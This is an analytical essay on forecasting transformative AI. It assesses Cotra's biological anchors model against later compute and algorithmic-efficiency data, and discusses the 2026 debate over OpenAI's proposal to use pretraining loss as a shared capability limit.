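F is the 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds pass before the model gets feedback on whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft may get none until the game ends.

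H was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Compute rises in proportion to H, so she split this approach into three cases. She added three other "anchors", based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
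| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the operations of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

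Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also reasoned that if a few million dollars' worth of compute were enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI.

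Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. When she weighted the anchors equally, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years barely changed, but the probabilities for five and ten years changed a lot.

### When someone could afford it

All these figures are for 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that varied by anchor. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

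Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. A rough version of her calculation is then

years = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth)

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 10¹¹ times as much, or 3 × 10³⁴. At a growth of 2.4-fold a year, reaching that level takes about 29 years, until 2049. Cotra's full model combined all the anchors and assumed a burst of spending before 2025, with limits on later growth. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

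### Why she didn't extend a line of past results

Filan asked Cotra why she had used biology instead of plotting what AI had been able to do over the past 50 years and extending the line. She called that approach "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and said people would never agree on what the vertical axis should measure. One person might think AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and conclude that full automation was a thousand years away, while another might say AI had already solved vision, hearing, movement and language and only needed a couple of years to combine them. She thought comparing AI with brains gave forecasters something a little more measurable and narrowed her own range to roughly 10 to 80 years.

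Cotra applied the complaint about the lack of a common scale to capability in general. She made the point in May 2021, ten months after the date on her report, so it is good evidence of what a leading compute forecaster thought at the time.

Cotra's report also discusses benchmarks, in a passage on algorithmic progress that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The available measurements covered narrow problems with "simple, well-defined benchmarks" that many researchers could work on directly. Researchers couldn't work directly on a transformative task, because nobody had yet trained a model to perform one. Cotra therefore thought the benchmarks probably exaggerated how fast algorithms would improve for transformative tasks, and she assumed a slower rate.

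### How the forecast fared

Alexander's review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that both Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices. They left out the growing length of training runs and underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when efficiency actually tripled each year.

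Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected. The gap compounds:

(10.7 / 3.6)⁵ ≈ 230

After five years, developers had about 230 times as much effective compute as forecast. Algorithms account for a factor of about 65, or (3.0 / 1.3)⁵, and physical compute for the remaining factor of 3.5.

*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 forum post that also tests Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data, gives a wider gap, with growth of about 12-fold a year against 2.5-fold. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 2,500. The expected rate is hard to pin down because Cotra assumed fast growth up to 2025 and slower growth afterwards.

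Her forecast of physical compute was more accurate than either comparison suggests. She assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run it knows of from that year, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her forecast was close even though she made it five years earlier, when the largest known run was more than a thousand times smaller.

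Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, predicted the same quantities less accurately than Cotra did. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran Cotra's model with predictions of prices, spending and algorithms from superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament. The model gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own figures gave 46% by 2050. The superforecasters made their predictions two years after Cotra made hers, but by 2023 Epoch AI's data already showed that some of their predictions for 2024 were wrong.

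### An image benchmark from 2012

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown.

Researchers measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs. They trained each network, mostly from public code, until it reached that accuracy, and counted the operations used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, partly because it learned with fewer passes through the images and partly because each pass took fewer operations. By this measure, the compute needed had halved every 16 months.

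The figure depended on details of the method. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Changing the learning rate schedule for the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

The choice of task mattered more. The 61-fold saving in translation over three years works out at nearly fourfold a year, compared with about 1.7-fold on ImageNet. These are the dates that different rates give for the medium-horizon anchor, keeping Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending and leaving out her limits on growth:

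| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3× | 2049 |
| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 1.7× | 2042 |
| Epoch AI's later data | 3.0× | 2035 |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 3.9× | 2033 |

Two tasks from the same paper give dates nine years apart. Cotra's adjustment for the narrowness of benchmarks added another seven years to the ImageNet date. Her reason for distrusting benchmarks was sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Even without it, her forecast of algorithmic gains based on the ImageNet rate would have been about 18 times too low after five years.

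Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains, and that progress is faster on the hardest tasks. That may be right, but a harder target on the same benchmark made little difference in the original study. When Hernandez and Brown raised the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet.

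They had given another reason to think 44-fold was too low. Their method starts with the first system to reach a given level, so it misses whatever made that level possible. For example, they guessed that a scaled-up version of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody would run that experiment, so the saving never appears in the data. In a summary of the work, OpenAI also warned that it had few data points and that the trend might not carry over to other tasks.

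### Efficiency at doing what?

The efficiency of an algorithm only has a meaning relative to some level of performance. If reaching a score s takes C₁ operations with old methods and C₂ with new ones, the gain is

A(s) = C₁(s) / C₂(s)

Effective compute adjusts raw compute for algorithmic progress, and nobody can calculate that adjustment without a measure of performance. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018, multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on ImageNet. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

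A newer estimate shows how much the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the measure of performance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, notes that the standard figure, a threefold gain per year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. It then looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds which ones reached each score on a broad capability index with the least training compute. On that measure, the compute needed to reach a given score fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. The sixfold estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index lies between the standard figure and this range.

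Some of the spread is real, because recent models get much of their ability from training after the main run, and the higher estimate includes that training. Test preparation probably accounts for some of the rest.

Cotra's method therefore moved the argument about the vertical axis into a term that looked technical and that she had spent little time on. The anchors also require a judgment about capability, since someone has to decide how much compute a model would need to be about as useful as a person.

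*Takeoff speeds update* shows the same dependence. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date only to late 2034. The post then added an estimate that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research work, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. With both changes, the model predicted late 2028. After allowing for slower growth and a range of scenarios, the post settled on a mean of 2030. The 2.5% came partly from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research, and partly from interviews with researchers, and the post says it is hard to ground in data.

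Alexander credits the corrected growth rates for the shift to 2030. By this account, they explain a little over half of it, and the rest came from judging what current models could already do.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The best-known critic, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, distrusted the anchors because a brain and an AI may use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected somebody to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's median, exactly 30 years away, fit a half-joking rule he cited, Platt's law, that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away.

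No new approach has displaced deep learning. Astral Codex Ten counts two sharp changes in AI progress, one in the growth of training compute around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Alexander doesn't think the second was the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky had also suspected that the exact design of GPT, trained with the methods of the time, would level off not much beyond GPT-4. Developers have since changed both the design and the training, so nobody has tested that exact claim, but models descended from GPT have gone much further.

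He was right, however, that Cotra's forecast was too late. He argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra thought or because someone found a better method first. The first possibility now looks much more likely than it did in 2020.

The anchors themselves have barely been tested. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reached about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025, above the lifetime anchor's median but thousands of times below the next anchor's. Transformative AI didn't arrive that year, so Cotra was probably right to give the lifetime anchor little weight. Alexander uses METR's time horizons to rule out the short-horizon anchor as well, but those measure how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's H is how long a model in training waits for feedback. A model that gets feedback on every word may still learn to do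 tasks that take a week.

### One number in a complicated model

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, since even the computing required by the evolution anchor eventually becomes affordable if prices keep falling. Alexander never found this convincing, because every forecast has background assumptions and chip prices turned out to be one of the things Cotra got right.

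But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about ImageNet classifiers. The general point that a few rough guesses could determine the output of a complicated model holds up very well, although nostalgebraist had picked the wrong guess as the main example.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra had used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She gave the compute requirement a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but her final dates did not reflect any uncertainty about how fast the other three would change. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also correctly guessed that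 algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

The growth rate deserved more of Cotra's attention than the anchors did. If the true rate is 10.7-fold a year, overestimating the compute requirement a thousandfold delays the forecast date by only about three years, while assuming 2.4-fold growth delays it by 18.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. His Cold Takes blog post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method gives a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach, and by the time somebody can afford it, somebody may well have done it or found a cheaper way. A new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected would only make AI arrive sooner.

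On this reading, the report would be wrong only if the 2050s passed without transformative AI. But a limit that may be 20 years too late was of little use for the decision Open Philanthropy faced. Cotra told Filan that the organisation cared most about whether there was a good case for a probability of transformative AI in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. She also said the median was the output she trusted most. The defence therefore supports the general method but not the date that people remember.

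Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the estimated compute requirement isn't far too low. If a transformative model needed some ability that 2020 methods couldn't produce even with more compute, the forecast date would not be an upper limit.

### The median compared with forecasts in late 2026

In August 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Alexander wrote in his early 2026 review that forecasts usually ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

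Forecasts have shortened again since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Cotra's model, transformative AI had about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030.

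These forecasts describe different events. AI could replace the best researchers some years before the world economy started doubling every two and a half years, because companies would still have to build factories, power stations and robots. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's dates and still expect the economy to reach Cotra's threshold in the 2030s or later.

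## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the weakening of compute as a measure

Cotra predicted the size of the largest training runs well, but by 2025 the largest runs were no longer reliably producing the best models. Each GPT model up to GPT-4.5 had taken more compute to train than the one before it. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute on GPT-5, released in August 2025, than on GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

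Epoch AI points out that this gap is about a year of progress among the best models. Ho and colleagues' equation implies that a gain that large takes about 28 times as much compute if algorithms stay the same. Someone who knew only the two FLOP counts would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly worse than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on that trend, twice the estimate for Grok 4.

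### Why less compute gave a better model

Developers train language models in two main stages. They first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful, for example by following instructions. Most models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, so a model's FLOP count reflected almost entirely pre-training.

Around September 2024, developers found a much more productive use for the second stage: reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems and learns to work through them at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was probably built by giving GPT-4o this training. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest MATH problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%.

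In a piece written with Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. By Ho and colleagues' equation, 10% more compute should have added less than half a point to the public capability index. Some of o1's gain came from thinking for longer during the test, which uses compute that a count of training operations doesn't include.

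Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its hypothetical example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods. Epoch AI calls this estimate rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

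This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could presumably have done even better by giving GPT-4.5 the same training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which cost more on a large model, and good practice problems take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as a disaster. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

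The reversal applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

### Whose operations count?

Deciding which operations to count toward a model's training compute used to be easy. Now developers often use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and used 3% of the compute. Counting only the small model's own training leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but adding the teacher's whole training run to every model that learned from it would count the same operations many times.

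Text written by other models raises the same problem. Epoch AI reports that generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of that model's pre-training budget, which is unusually high. Developers also train separate models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates add pre-training to post-training and leave out extras such as generated text. This rule is workable, but the share of compute it omits can change from year to year.

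### Estimating a secret number

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, so outsiders have to estimate it from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, with both ranges running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips managed 35% of that, the low and high figures give

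40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two results differ by a factor of 4.6, but the number of chips and the length of the run are unlikely to both be at the low end or both at the high end. If the two errors are independent, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile spans a factor of about three, not counting uncertainty about the 35%. Epoch AI used the estimates to calculate the cost of the run, because it had better evidence on the chips and the dates than on the number of operations.

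Prices provide a weaker clue. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, records that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input text as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for its output. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4.5 would have 10 to 15 times as many active parameters. Training it would then have taken 10 to 15 times the compute with the same amount of data, or 100 to 225 times if OpenAI had increased the data in proportion. The notes quote an OpenAI engineer as saying the aim was a tenfold jump.

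Outsiders seldom find out how far off their estimates of training compute were. In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He added that people outside the company generally overestimate its training compute.

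Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, compared the disclosure with his own figures in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. He now thinks that 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each are more likely. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives

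6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

His estimate fell by a factor of about four, and the new one is still a guess, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit and didn't name the models it covers.

Part of Nesov's correction concerned the precision of the arithmetic. Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and he puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore take quite different amounts of chip time.

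A threefold or fourfold error in estimated compute hardly affects a long trend, but it can reverse the order of two models from the same year. Errors in the same direction are also worse than random ones. If outsiders overestimate the compute used for every Claude model, averaging more of their estimates won't correct the error.

### Did later models restore the old order?

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. If a developer spends P on pre-training and a fraction r of that on post-training, then

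total compute = P(1 + r)

Tripling post-training compute raises total training compute by only 2% when post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, but doubles the total when the two use equal amounts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months. Developers would then have used up the gains that required little extra compute, and further growth in post-training would raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

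GPT-6 came out in September 2026, but OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute figure needed to test the prediction. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the company has not returned to the old pattern of each advance using more compute. McCandlish said that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 had used at least five times that amount the year before. However, Nesov notes that the disclosure covers "most" models, so Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

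For some time, the largest training runs had been producing the best models less often, so a forecaster who plotted each year's largest run was tracking different models from one who plotted each year's best. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times its compute. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would multiply compute by more than 50 over that period. Some of the biggest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

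AI companies' total compute has kept rising. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Much of the compute behind a new model now goes into running experiments and generating data, so total spending may track progress better than the size of a single training run does. But it doesn't help in comparing two models from the same company, and it can include the cost of serving customers.

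In 2025, Epoch AI still saw reasons to measure compute. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch also expected new capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that last reason. The disclosure also matters for regulation, because California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold in their AI safety laws. Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

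### Costa's audit

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records, then wrote about why he couldn't. His sample runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 62 models, 27 of them closed and 35 open for anyone to download. He found no compute figure for 19 models, all of them closed. The 26 models with a METR time horizon were also all closed, which is why only seven models had both figures.

A line fitted through these seven points is a poor guide to the other models, because companies choose whether to disclose compute, and in this sample the newest closed models are the ones without figures. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random.

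The time horizons have a problem of their own, because METR changed its test. Seven models had results on both versions, and Costa fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months would therefore appear to double every 5.8 months, without any change in the models. A slope of 1 would have multiplied every horizon by the same number and left the growth rate unchanged.

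The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the distortion could be very small or about twice as large as estimated. Costa calculates that such a comparison would need about 31 models to detect a 10% change in slope reliably. His method also ignores the uncertainty in the old horizons.

He tried the same comparison on six models with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 when he used raw percentages and 0.98 when he first converted them with the S-curve formula, so the new test stretched the scale only when measured in raw percentages.

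One author selected this sample, partly to suit his planned analysis, and he lists four models he knows he left out. The figure of 19 out of 27 is therefore not an estimate for closed models in general. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, so many of them could share the same errors. But the shortage of compute figures for leading models is easy to confirm elsewhere. Pimpale and colleagues had encountered it the year before.

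### Perplexity, a measure between compute and scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text they have not seen. The usual figure is the prediction loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on this number, and to stay within each limit until they understood their models better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that about a week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on AI's abilities.

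OpenAI released the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

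Loss avoids several problems with test scores. It has no pass mark, so it improves when a model raises the probability of the right token from 40% to 41%, even if the model still fails every problem on a hard test. It changes smoothly as models get better, and no model is close to a perfect result. Unlike a FLOP count, it also reflects better algorithms. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) preferred it to compute for this reason, since much of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

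The smooth scale still lacks a clear unit, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5, that fall was 35% of the possible reduction from GPT-4o's level. If it is 0.7, the fall was 70%, and much less improvement remains.

The average loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file is 900, the average is 0.90 when the file has 1,000 tokens but 1.00 when longer tokens reduce the count to 900, although the predictions are no worse. OpenAI changed how it split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the graph may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but developers would still need to use the same test text.

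### What the losses say about GPT-4.5

OpenAI's figures also support Epoch AI's estimate from the year before. On the graph, GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and GPT-4.5 is about level with GPT-5.5. So OpenAI's models of late 2025 predicted text less well than GPT-4.5 did, as one would expect if OpenAI had pre-trained them with less compute. This evidence is indirect, but it comes from OpenAI's own measurements rather than satellite images.

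It also means that loss gives the same wrong comparison as compute. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Cotra and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and an unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November. Getting from 0.732 to that range would take about two and a half to four months at the new rate, compared with about a year and a half to two and a half years at the old one.

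The evidence for the bend comes from only a few models, and OpenAI says the test set is small. It is also unclear what was being forecast. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the axis.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He and McCandlish had worked on the 2020 paper that established how loss falls with compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to using it as a limit.

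His main one is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the stage that includes reasoning training. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post. The scores are from Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
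| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites GPT-4o and o3, whose scores differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own test data, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

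Loss worked better when the training method changed less. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, beat GPT-4o on both loss and capability. Among the Claude models of 2026, loss and score mostly moved together:

| Model | Loss on Anthropic's data | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
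| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Another unreleased model, from August, departs slightly from the pattern because it has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Anthropic's losses look far better than OpenAI's only because the companies used different test data, so the two tables don't show which company's models predict text better.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. Under a limit on loss, a developer would want its model's loss to look worse than it is. It could change how it ends pre-training, add other training objectives, or let the format of its training text drift from that of the test. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of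 limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model trained on text without the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They support a limit on perplexity but think other ways of slowing AI development would work better.

Forecasters need to worry less about gaming while there is no limit on loss, because developers then have little reason to make their losses look bad. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which is a problem for forecasters with or without a limit. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push companies towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which would make loss a worse guide to capability just as regulators came to depend on it.

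He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with targeted safety tests, capability scores taken after all training is complete, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. There is already one sign that loss and capability can diverge again. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's losses had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while improvement on the capability index had not sped up nearly as much.
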